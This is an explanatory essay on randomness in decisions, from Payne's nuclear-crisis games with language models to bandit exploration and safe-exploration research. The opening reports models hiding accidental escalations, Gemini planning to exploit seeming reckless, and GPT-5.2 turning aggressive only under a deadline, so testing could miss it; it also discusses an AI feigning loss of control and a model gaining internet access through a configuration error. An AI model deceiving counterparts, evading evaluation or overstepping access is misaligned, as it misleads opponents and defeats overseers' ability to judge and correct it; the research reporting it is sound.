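GPT-5.2 surprised its opponents more effectively, apparently without trying to seem mad. It was restrained in games with no deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for caution, then chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes near the end. Gemini had just forecast that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces. The surprise helped GPT-5.2 win, but it could not work as a threat because Gemini did not foresee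 the danger until it was too late to give way.

### Accidents that look like decisions

Payne's games also included random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser action it had chosen.

These accidents resemble Schelling's roulette wheel but lack its most important feature, the opponent's knowledge that chance is involved. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was one. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The simulation prompted models to consider telling their opponents, but no model told them. Some tried to exploit the confusion. After one accident, Gemini planned to take advantage of seeming more reckless than it was.

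The models treated their opponents' accidents as evidence of bad character. After an accidental escalation by Claude, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude had a consistent bias towards escalation. Human leaders make the same mistake, which has long worried people who study crises. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, and less often after actions at or above the level of nuclear use.

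### What these games can show

Payne's experiment shows that some language models can reason about feigned irrationality and act on it. It also shows that a model can look restrained under one set of instructions and become aggressive under another, so a safety test without a deadline could miss the change.

The game gives a much poorer estimate of how often a model would do these things outside it. One of the two leaders had a biography that described him as unpredictable, dramatic and fond of bravado, and several of the statements about useful unpredictability came from models playing him. Some of Gemini's feigned madness may therefore have come from following the role it was given. The role cannot explain all of it, because all three models played both leaders and GPT-5.2 hardly ever reasoned this way.

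The scoring also makes Payne's games a poor test of whether a shared risk of catastrophe leads a player to back down. On each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that launched an all-out attack automatically lost only if its opponent did the same on that turn. Such an attack could therefore be a way to win, whereas in the payoff example disaster means a loss of 100 against a prize of 10.

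Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. He also cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario it came with. He doesn't suggest that language models should make nuclear decisions, and is more concerned about their use in choosing targets or assessing an enemy's intentions.

### Handing the threat to a machine

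A machine's threats might be more credible than a person's. A fixed program with a published probability could be far more convincing than a president who acts crazy. Schelling's box works because its owner cannot change his mind, and Schelling adds that the more automatic the mechanism is, the less reason the enemy has to test the owner's nerve. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that an automated system can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control.

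But the opponent would have to verify that program, and a government is unlikely to let an enemy inspect its weapons software. A language model would be worse, because even its developers' forecasts of rare actions can be wrong by a factor of ten. With an error that large, the opponent in the example could mistake a 10% risk, which would make it give way, for a 1% risk, which it would ignore. Both sides would then run the full 10% risk, and the threat would achieve nothing.

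Threats that rely on chance are harder to use when the system acts quickly, because the other side has less time to back down. Schelling's wheel spins once a day, so the Russians have time to notice, argue and withdraw. If an automated system took a 1% risk of disaster every second, the chance of disaster within a minute would be about 45%, and most of the people who could order a withdrawal would not yet have heard about the crisis. Lowering the risk per second would help only if the designers knew how many decisions the system would make before anyone could respond.

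If both sides use fast automated systems, each system may also treat the other's faults as deliberate moves, as the models in Payne's games did. One system's accident could lead the other to escalate, and the first might then treat that escalation as unprovoked. A human leader can phone the other side to say that a launch was a mistake. Designers could give automated systems a similar channel, but an opponent has reason to doubt the message, since an attacker would send it too.

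A threatener also cannot easily appear unpredictable only to its enemies. Nixon kept the purpose of his alert from the generals who carried it out. Similarly, if an AI system feigned a loss of control, its own operators could not tell from its behaviour whether they needed to shut it down.

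## When a random choice can beat the best fixed choice

A threat that relies on chance makes sense only against an opponent. An agent acting alone has much less reason to choose at random, because if it knows how good each action is, it can take the best one.

### Why a random choice cannot beat the best option

Suppose the warehouse robot at a blocked aisle expects to save 2 minutes by waiting, 7 by taking a detour and 4 by calling a human. If it chooses among these with its usual probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its expected utility is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.2 minutes, compared with 7 minutes if it always takes the detour.

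No other probabilities would save more than 7. If the actions have expected utilities U_1 to U_k, the agent draws them with probabilities p_1 to p_k, and U_max is the highest of the utilities, then

p_1U_1 + … + p_kU_k ≤ p_1U_max + … + p_kU_max = U_max

The expected utility of a random choice is an average of the actions' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so it cannot exceed the utility of the best action. The two are equal only if every action the agent might draw ties for best, in which case choosing at random neither helps nor hurts.

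The same holds for whole plans. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) explains that an agent who randomly picks one complete plan at the start and then follows it faces a lottery over plans, so it cannot do better than the best plan.

The proof relies on six assumptions:

- There is one agent, and nobody else has a claim on the result or has to agree to the choice.
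- The objective is correct, so the action that scores highest really is the best.
- The agent has probabilities it can trust for what each action will lead to.
- The agent remembers what it has seen and done, so it can tell one decision from another.
- Computation is free, so finding the best action costs nothing.
- Nobody predicts the choice, so the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes and not on how it chose.

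### Yudkowsky's case against noise

Computer scientists often report that an algorithm works better with some randomness. But Yudkowsky argues in *Worse Than Random* (2008) that randomness helps only when the fixed method was doing something stupid, and that anyone who can see the stupidity should be able to design a fixed method that beats both the original and the randomized version.

One of his examples is a lock with a code of four numbers, each with 20 possible values, which makes 160,000 possible codes. Somebody who enters 0-0-0-0 over and over will almost certainly never open it. Entering random codes opens it after 160,000 tries on average, though there is a 37% chance that it is still shut after that many. Working through the codes in order never repeats a code, so it takes about 80,000 tries on average and at most 160,000.

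Random codes beat 0-0-0-0 only because a code that has failed once will fail again. If the lock changed its code every second, entering 0-0-0-0 forever would work as well as anything else. The improvement therefore comes from knowing that the code stays the same, and the systematic method makes fuller use of that knowledge.

Yudkowsky explains noise in machine learning the same way. Suppose a neural network sees 70 blue cards and 30 red ones, but overreacts to each card and puts the chance of blue at 90%. Its programmer could shuffle in random cards, half of each colour, until the estimate falls to 70%. The two errors partly cancel, but the noise may hide a real pattern, such as seven blue cards always coming before three red ones. Making the network react less to each card would correct the estimate without hiding such patterns. In an earlier mailing-list post, *the virtues of noise* (2003),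 he accepted that noise might be a good approximation to a better training method while needing little computation.

He makes two exceptions. Randomness can protect against an intelligent adversary, and it can be worth using when a better method's gains wouldn't justify the extra computation.

### Ten experts and an adversary

In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky considers a harder case, in which there seems to be a mathematical proof that randomising reduces mistakes.

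The algorithm combines the advice of several experts. *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* (Blum, 1998) uses the example of predicting rain. Every day, each expert says yes or no. The algorithm gives each expert a starting weight of 1, predicts the answer with more total weight behind it, and halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. It assumes nothing about how good the experts are, so it is designed only to do nearly as well as the best of them.

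Suppose there are ten experts and the best one makes 20 mistakes. The algorithm makes a mistake only when at least half the weight is on the wrong answer, and halving that weight removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, the total is therefore at most 10 × (3/4)^M. It cannot be less than the best expert's own weight, which is (1/2)^20. So

(1/2)^20 ≤ 10 × (3/4)^M, which gives M ≤ (20 + log₂ 10) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 56

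The randomised version predicts rain with a probability equal to the share of the weight that is on rain. If a share F_i is on the wrong answer on day i, the chance of a mistake that day is F_i, and the total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − F_i/2. So

(1/2)^20 ≤ 10 × (1 − F_1/2)(1 − F_2/2)(1 − F_3/2)…

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − x) is never less than x, gives

expected mistakes = F_1 + F_2 + F_3 + … ≤ 2(ln 10 + 20 ln 2) ≈ 32

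The table compares the two versions on a single day.

| Share of weight on the wrong answer | Mistakes, fixed version | Expected mistakes, randomised version | Weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 49% | 0 | 0.49 | 24.5% |
| 51% | 1 | 0.51 | 25.5% |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 45% |

The fixed version does worst on days when slightly more than half the weight is on the wrong answer, because it makes a whole mistake and learns little from it. The randomised version makes about half a mistake on average on such days. When most of the weight is on the right answer, the fixed version does better.

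Yudkowsky points out that these bounds are only upper limits, and a lower limit does not prove that a method makes fewer mistakes. But in the worst case, the randomised version is expected to make fewer. Suppose five experts always predict rain, five always predict dry weather, and an adversary who knows the algorithm controls the weather. The adversary can work out what any fixed rule will predict and make it wrong every day. After 40 days the rule has made 40 mistakes, while each expert in one of the two groups has made at most 20. The randomised version would make no more than about 32 on average. The course notes *Randomized Weighted Majority Algorithm* make the same argument with two experts.

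The gap widens over a longer contest. The adversary can always force a fixed rule to make at least twice as many mistakes as the best expert. Blum shows that with a gentler penalty than halving, the randomised version can bring the ratio of its mistakes to the best expert's arbitrarily close to one, but this makes the constant added to the total larger.

All of this depends on the adversary not seeing the draw. Yudkowsky imagines giving the adversary a copy of the algorithm's random numbers. The algorithm works as before, but the adversary can now make every prediction wrong, so the guarantee of 32 disappears. He therefore expects the fixed version to do better on most real problems, where the weather does not respond to the forecast. A reader of his post simulated experts with independent errors and found that the randomised version did worse on average, although both versions did far better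 than their bounds.

Randomising also has a practical advantage when there is no adversary. Blum notes that the algorithm can draw one expert, with probability proportional to the expert's weight, and follow that expert alone. This works even when the experts' recommendations cannot sensibly be combined by voting, as with whole strategies, and the algorithm has to run only one expert to make its prediction.

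### Guarantees when the odds are unknown

In the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that randomness never improves average performance for somebody who knows how likely each input is. But people who write software usually have little idea what inputs it will get. When Yudkowsky described what to do "once you know" the probabilities, Aaronson replied that knowing them was an enormous assumption.

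Suppose a parcel is in one of two lockers and you have time to open only one. If you always open the left locker, you will find the parcel every time or never, depending on where it is. If you toss a coin to choose, you have an even chance wherever it is. Somebody who thinks the parcel is 60% likely to be in the left locker should open that one, and somebody who thinks the two lockers are equally likely gains nothing from the coin. But only the coin guarantees an even chance without any assumption about where the parcel is.

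In one of Aaronson's examples, the difference is much larger. Suppose a string of a million bits contains 250,000 1s, all in the left half or all in the right, and the task is to find out which. A fixed procedure may have to read 250,001 bits, because the first 250,000 it reads could all be 0s. Reading bits at random takes four tries on average to find a 1, however the string is arranged, and the position of that 1 shows which half contains them all. Another commenter noted that a fixed procedure that alternates between the halves would do just as well averaged over all possible arrangements, but would do badly every time on some of them.

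Bad inputs can also arise by accident. A simple version of quicksort, a sorting method, splits a list around its first item, then does the same to each part. Sorting a million items takes about 25 million comparisons if they are in random order but 500 billion if they are already in order, and people often sort lists that are. Splitting around a randomly chosen item makes such a slow run extremely unlikely for any list. Yudkowsky's approach would be to split around the middle item instead, because ordered lists are common. That handles ordered lists, but some other arrangement will then be slow.

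In *The Power of Noise* (2014), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt accepts the proof but argues that worst-case guarantees suit software engineering, where people want to build parts that others can reuse. If a part works only when its inputs follow a certain distribution, nobody can check this from a single input, and every program that uses the part may have to meet a similar requirement. A worst-case guarantee avoids these problems because it covers every input.

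Steinhardt also describes a trade that needs a lottery. A seller values an object at $800 and a buyer values it at $1,000, but the buyer has only $500. They can agree that the buyer pays $450 for a 50% chance of getting the object. The seller gives up $400 of expected value for $450, and the buyer pays $450 for $500 of expected value, so each gains $50 on average. Each would prefer to have both the money and the object, but the other would never agree. The proof does not cover this case because two people have to agree on the choice.

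Nobody knows how much speed randomness can add in general. Most theorists believe that every problem a randomised algorithm can solve in a reasonable time, with a negligible chance of error, also has a reasonably fast deterministic solution, but after decades of work they have no proof. Even a proof might not show that understanding a problem can replace randomness. Steinhardt expects such a proof to rely on pseudo-random numbers good enough to use in place of random ones, which would make the algorithm deterministic without anyone understanding its inputs better.

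Yudkowsky and Aaronson both accept the mathematics and differ mainly over what to do without trustworthy probabilities. Yudkowsky would use whatever knowledge is available, while Aaronson wants protection in case that knowledge is wrong. Aaronson's position seems stronger for software that will meet inputs its designers didn't anticipate. But his guarantees hold only on average over the random draws or with high probability, so they are less reassuring when one bad draw can do permanent damage.

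### Replacing samples with understanding

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is testing a version of Yudkowsky's claim on neural networks. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC conjectures that an algorithm that doesn't sample could estimate the average at least as accurately in the same time, if it had a suitable description of the network's structure.

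Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is one in 10¹⁸, so testers would need about 10¹⁸ random runs to see one case. Someone who knew about these conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), ARC reports methods that beat random sampling on simple networks with random weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best methods sometimes matched sampling's accuracy while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The methods do not yet work on trained networks, and ARC acknowledged when announcing a contest to improve them that they break down as networks get deeper.

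The early results of that contest, which used networks 32 layers deep, are mixed. They come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a summary written with help from a language model, so the figures need caution. In one comparison, independent random inputs gave about 2.4 times the squared error of a carefully designed set. In another, a new method that avoided sampling had about eight times the error of a designed set. Careful design beat plain randomness, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the successful entrants still ran the network on thousands of inputs, and at least one rotated the designed set at random first.

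### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a case in which randomness helps an agent who has no opponent, knows all the payoffs and can do the arithmetic. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. If he leaves the motorway at the first exit, he ends up in a disastrous area (payoff 0). The second exit takes him home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

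He has only two fixed plans, because he must do the same thing at both intersections. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1. Now suppose he makes a fresh random draw at each intersection and continues with probability p. He gets home if he continues at the first and exits at the second, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

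4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3.

| Probability of continuing | First exit (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 33% | 22% | 44% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

Randomizing helps the driver only because he forgets. A driver who remembered passing the first intersection would exit at the second and get 4. The forgetful driver cannot follow that plan, but a separate random draw at each intersection gives him some chance of continuing at the first and exiting at the second.

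Drawing once in the bar would not help. If he drew "always continue" with probability p and "always exit" otherwise, his expected payoff would be p, which is never more than 1. The same would happen if he used a pseudo-random generator that restarted from the same seed at each intersection. A generator that kept its place between draws would record how many draws he had made, and he would do better to use it as a counter.

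Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell with proving in 1957 that a fresh random draw at each decision can beat every fixed plan only if the agent can meet two decisions on the same journey that it cannot tell apart. If it has merely forgotten something it once knew, some fixed plan does at least as well as any random one.

Isbell was thinking of an organisation whose members share the same interests and act on the same instructions but cannot communicate. Two identical warehouse robots that meet head-on in a narrow aisle are in a similar position. If both follow the same fixed rule, both wait or both back up, and neither gets through. If each backs up with probability 1/2, there is an even chance on each attempt that exactly one does. Numbering the robots and having the lower-numbered one back up would work every time, much as a working memory would solve the driver's problem.

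The example is famous mainly because the driver can want to change his plan after he sets off, even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect. Suppose he plans to continue at every intersection. When he reaches one, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel.

The puzzle remains even with the random plan. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 always reaches the first intersection and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so whenever he is at an intersection, he should think there is a 60% chance that it is the first. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that if he could then choose a new probability of continuing at this intersection and any later one, he would pick 1/3 instead of 2/3.

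Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* sets out their reasoning. What the driver does at one intersection cannot change what he does at the other, so he should treat the probability of continuing at the other as fixed at 2/3. Exiting is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average if this is the first intersection and 1 if it is the second, or 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two are equal, he has no reason to depart from his plan. The two sides disagree about how he should reason on the road, but they agree that continuing with probability 2/3 is the best plan he could make in the bar.

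### Which assumption fails

Each good reason for choosing at random involves the failure of at least one of the proof's assumptions.

| Use of randomness | Main assumption that fails | What the draw can do |
|---|---|---|
| Varying a guard's route | Nobody predicts the choice | Stop an opponent from preparing for the next move |
| Randomised trials and exploration | Known probabilities | Gather evidence about what the actions do |
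| Random sampling and randomised quicksort | Free computation, and often known probabilities | Avoid the cost of analysing every input |
| Drawing among good actions instead of taking the top-scoring one | Correct objective | Reduce the chance of picking an action whose score is badly wrong |
| Lotteries between people with equal claims | One agent | Give each person the same chance |
| The absent-minded driver | Full memory | Make different actions possible at decisions he cannot tell apart |

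When an assumption fails, the proof no longer rules out a benefit from randomness, but repairing the assumption may be better. The driver would do better with a note on his dashboard than by flipping a coin, and designers who can correct a faulty objective gain more by doing so than by using randomness to compensate for it. The agent cannot repair some failures, however. For example, a guard cannot stop a burglar from watching, and a programmer cannot foresee every list that users will want to sort.

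## Random actions taken in order to learn

The proof that a random choice cannot beat the best fixed one assumes that the agent already has reliable probabilities for what each action will do. A learner can often get those probabilities only by acting and seeing what happens. Engineers use the term "exploration" for taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn what they do.

### Why the best-looking action is not enough

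Suppose the warehouse robot knows three detours around a blocked aisle and has recorded how often each one led to on-time delivery.

| Detour | Attempts | On time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 600 |
| B | 1,000 | 400 |
| C | 5 | 2 |

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) provides the figures for this example. A robot that always takes the detour with the best record will keep taking A and never learn whether B or C is better. It is right to ignore B, because after 1,000 attempts B is almost certainly worse. But the robot has tried C only five times. If it began by treating every success rate as equally likely, there is still about an 18% chance that C is better than A.

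The possible loss from trying C is small compared with the possible gain. If C's true success rate is 40%, another 50 attempts will make about 10 more parcels late than using A would. If the true rate is 70%, switching to C will get about 1,000 more parcels delivered on time over the next 10,000 blockages.

An agent that never explores can also get stuck on an inferior action after early luck. Russo and colleagues simulate three actions that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the agent happens to succeed twice with the worst one, it will prefer that action to the other two, which it has never tried and rates at 50%. Further attempts bring its estimate for that action down towards 70%, but that is still above 50%, so the agent may never try anything else.

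### Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling

Epsilon-greedy exploration gives the agent a small fixed probability, ε, of acting at random. At each blockage, the robot does the following:

1. It works out each detour's success rate from the record.
2. With probability 1 − ε, it takes the detour with the highest rate.
3. Otherwise, it picks from all the detours with equal probability.
4. It adds the result to the record.

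The rule is simple to program, but it picks B, which is almost certainly worse than A, as often as C, which might be better. It wastes more attempts when there are many actions and most are known to be bad.

Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, applies the random draw to the agent's beliefs:

1. For each detour, the robot keeps a probability distribution over the possible success rates. After s successes and f failures, the probability of a rate θ is proportional to θ^s (1 − θ)^f.
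2. It draws one rate at random from each distribution.
3. It takes the detour with the highest drawn rate.
4. It adds the result to the record, which changes that detour's distribution.

The robot might draw 0.61 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.48 for C, and take A. At the next blockage it might draw 0.59, 0.41 and 0.66, and take C. The draws for A stay close to 0.6 because the robot has a lot of evidence about A, while the draws for C vary widely. The chance that a detour gets the highest draw equals the probability the robot currently assigns to that detour being the best.

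| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best record | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | almost 0% | 18% |

If the next five attempts on C all fail, its share falls below 1%. The same method works when the agent is uncertain about more than a few success rates. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) describes the general version, in which the agent draws a hypothesis about the whole problem and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

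An agent can also explore without acting randomly. Upper confidence bound methods add a bonus to the estimated value of actions the agent knows little about, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Russo and colleagues compared these methods with Thompson sampling in a simulated service that recommended 100 of 1,000 items at a time. Over 20,000 rounds, Thompson sampling got about 72 fewer clicks than the best possible recommendations would have. The shortfall was 1,223 with a standard bonus, 135 with no bonus, and 115 with a carefully tuned one. They add that tuned bonuses sometimes do as well as Thompson sampling or better. The agent learns from the attempts themselves, and the random draw is a convenient way to spread them over the promising actions.

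### One fatal action among a hundred

Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions, one of which would destroy it, and explores with ε = 1%. At each step, it has a 1 in 100 chance of acting at random, and a random action has a 1 in 100 chance of being the fatal one, so the risk per step is 1 in 10,000. Its chance of taking the fatal action within 10,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

Thompson sampling can be even more dangerous at the start. An agent with the same beliefs about 100 untried actions has a 1% chance of choosing each one first. It cannot learn to avoid a fatal action by trying it, because it would not survive to apply the lesson.

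Designers can reduce ε as the agent learns. If ε is 1/t at step t, the chance of taking the fatal action within 10,000 steps is lower, at about 9%. That chance rises to about 13% over a million steps and approaches certainty if the agent runs forever. Reducing ε faster could keep the total risk low, but the agent might then stop exploring before it finds the best action.

### An agent that has to try everything

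Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that more sophisticated exploration does not escape this conflict if the agent has to meet a standard called asymptotic optimality. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) introduced two versions of the standard. The strong one requires that

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as time goes on

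Here h is everything the agent has seen and done so far. V^π(h) is the average reward the agent can expect from then on under policy π, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for less. V*(h) is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. The gap between V*(h) and V^π(h) must shrink to zero with probability 1 in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The weak version requires only that the average gap over time shrinks to zero.

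Both versions compare the agent with the best that could be done from its current situation. An agent caught in a trap, where nothing it does makes any difference, is doing as well as possible by this measure. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore warns that the standard gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps.

The one assumption Cohen and colleagues make about the real environment, called "No Heaven", is that no course of action earns close to the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, they prove that for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or lose access to it. Losing access means that after some point the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

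If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this ability "incapacitated". The loss wouldn't matter for a chess program, but an autopilot that can no longer crash the plane has probably lost control of it. For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result, in which opportunities for the event may continue but become too infrequent to count as regular.

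The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it keeps coming across a red button but presses it only five times in its whole existence. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the sixth press, which brings maximum reward forever. The agent never presses a sixth time, so its experience is the same in both. In the second environment, it passes up maximum reward forever every time it sees the button, and its own prospects stay below the maximum because of the No Heaven assumption. This gap never closes, so the agent fails the standard in an environment where it had to succeed. The same argument works for any finite number of presses, so the agent must keep pressing the button forever.

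If every press has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving endless presses is zero.

### Does the theorem apply to real systems?

The theorem concerns an infinite future and puts no limit on how long the guaranteed result takes, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still not reach that result while people have a use for the agent.

The standard also requires success in environments nobody expects to encounter. A reader of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, objected that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow and can skip the exploration that such a possibility would require. The author replied that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic uncertainties still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

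The reader's objection is strong for ordinary tasks. The warehouse robot can try a new detour if its engineers are confident that the worst outcome is a late parcel, and it doesn't need to test driving down the lift shaft. The author's reply is stronger when nobody can put a limit on the worst outcome.

Designers can also choose a different standard, Bayes-optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, including the value of anything it would learn, and it may eventually decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. An example from Cohen and colleagues can be pictured as a lever that always pays 0.5 and a button that pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% probability that the button will never pay and a 25% probability that it pays already. Pressing it once at the start gives an expected value of 0.5875, compared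 with 0.5 for always pulling the lever. If a press at step 100 pays nothing, the chance that the button will ever pay is about 1%. Another press would be worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should not press the button again.

Another reader asked why the paper did not simply recommend Bayes-optimal agents. The author answered that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its starting beliefs, and that almost any behaviour is Bayes-optimal under some set of them. An agent with badly chosen starting beliefs could still explore recklessly.

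The theorem is therefore better evidence against asymptotic optimality as a goal than for any forecast about real systems. Cohen and colleagues also use it this way. One of them, they write, wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never tested it, even though he might have been missing a great deal.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It keeps two sets of beliefs, one about how its environment works and one about how its mentor behaves. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn from letting the mentor act for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

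They prove that Mentee's probability of handing over control falls to zero over time, and that its expected reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would get from the same position. It can do better than the mentor by combining what it has learned into a better plan. In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a large penalty forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, one of which used Thompson sampling. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

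However, Mentee may never discover the best policy if the mentor never shows it anything that suggests that policy. Its safety also depends on having a trustworthy and available mentor. Even with a perfect mentor, Mentee could destroy itself while in control by taking an action it wrongly believed to be good. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee only safe exploration, not safe behaviour overall. Mentee is also an idealised design, since no real computer could fully carry out its calculations over every computable environment.

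An agent does need some outside knowledge, though. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information cannot tell which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. The paper objects to standards that judge an agent only from its current position, because under those standards an agent that chose Hell would count as a success.

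Their own agent asks a mentor for help whenever a situation differs too much from those it has seen. They compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so falling into a trap counts against it. They prove that both the average shortfall and the rate of asking for help shrink towards zero, even if some mistakes are permanent. The proof assumes that similar situations call for similar actions and that the mentor's way of acting is learnable in a standard technical sense. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that without such an assumption, an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

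Becoming self-sufficient may also take a very long time. In the 2025 result, the guaranteed upper limit on the total shortfall over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions in which situations can differ. Ignoring constants, after a million steps the limit on the average shortfall per step has fallen to about 3% of its starting value if n is 1, but only to about 53% if n is 10.

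### Where random trial is safe enough

Random exploration is low-risk in a simulator, where an agent can take a fatal action a thousand times and start again, provided that the simulation resembles the world and the agent's actions stay inside it. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will still meet situations in use that its training did not cover. Containment matters for every kind of training. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked.

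Outside a simulator, random actions are easier to justify when people can undo the results. Some researchers restrict an agent to actions that will probably let it return to its current state. A robot could try an unfamiliar aisle if it could back out, but not a one-way ramp. The restriction protects only against harm that backing out would undo, so it doesn't cover injuries to a pedestrian the robot hits.

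Designers can also screen the actions in advance and let the agent explore only among those that pass. If they remove the fatal action from the list of 100, the 63% risk disappears. Even screening that misses it one time in 100 would cut the risk to under 1%. Russo and colleagues describe a version of Thompson sampling that considers only actions whose expected reward exceeds some minimum. An action that starts below the minimum can join the list later if similar actions turn out well. But the minimum will exclude an action because it could cause a rare disaster only if the designers have included the disaster's harm in the expected reward.

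Recent methods let the agent widen the safe set as it learns. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws several models of how a robot and its surroundings might behave, and allows only behaviour that satisfies the safety constraints in all of them. Thompson sampling draws one model and acts as if it were true, which is dangerous if that model omits a hazard. Checking several models gives more protection, but a hazard that appears in only 5% of plausible models would still be absent from all 20 of 20 independent draws about 36% of the time, and from all 100 of 100 draws about 0.6% of the time. Vignola and colleagues prove that their method is safe with high probability under certain technical conditions, and they have tested it on real robots.

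*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats the agent's safe zone and its model of the environment as improving together. The agent gathers data inside the zone to refine the model, and a better model lets it recognise a larger zone as safe. The paper proves that this continues until neither can improve the other any further. The agent reaches that point without having to take risky actions, though the final zone may still exclude the best action.

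### Randomised trials

A learner can draw the wrong conclusion from its attempts if whatever leads it to choose an action also affects the outcome. Suppose the warehouse robot calls a human only at the worst blockages. Its record will show long delays after calls, even if calling is the quickest way to clear a bad blockage. Statisticians call this confounding, because the record mixes the effect of the call with the effect of the blockage that prompted it.

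Medical researchers run randomised controlled trials to avoid the same problem. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Doctors give it mostly to their sickest patients, and nobody records how sick each patient was. The table shows what happens on average with 100 patients in each group.

| Who decides | Group | Severe cases | Mild cases | Recoveries |
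|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Drug | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Doctors | No drug | 20 | 80 | 70 |
| Coin toss | Drug | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Coin toss | No drug | 50 | 50 | 55 |

The drug appears to lower the recovery rate by 20 percentage points when doctors choose who receives it, but assigning it by coin toss shows the true gain of 10 points. If the doctors had recorded severity, a statistician could have compared patients who were equally ill. Tossing a coin also balances the groups, on average, for differences nobody has thought of measuring.

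The difference between randomly assigned groups matches a treatment's true benefit only on average. With 100 patients per group, chance typically moves the difference by about 7 percentage points in either direction, so a single trial of this size could easily miss the benefit. With 1,000 per group, the typical error falls to about 2 points.

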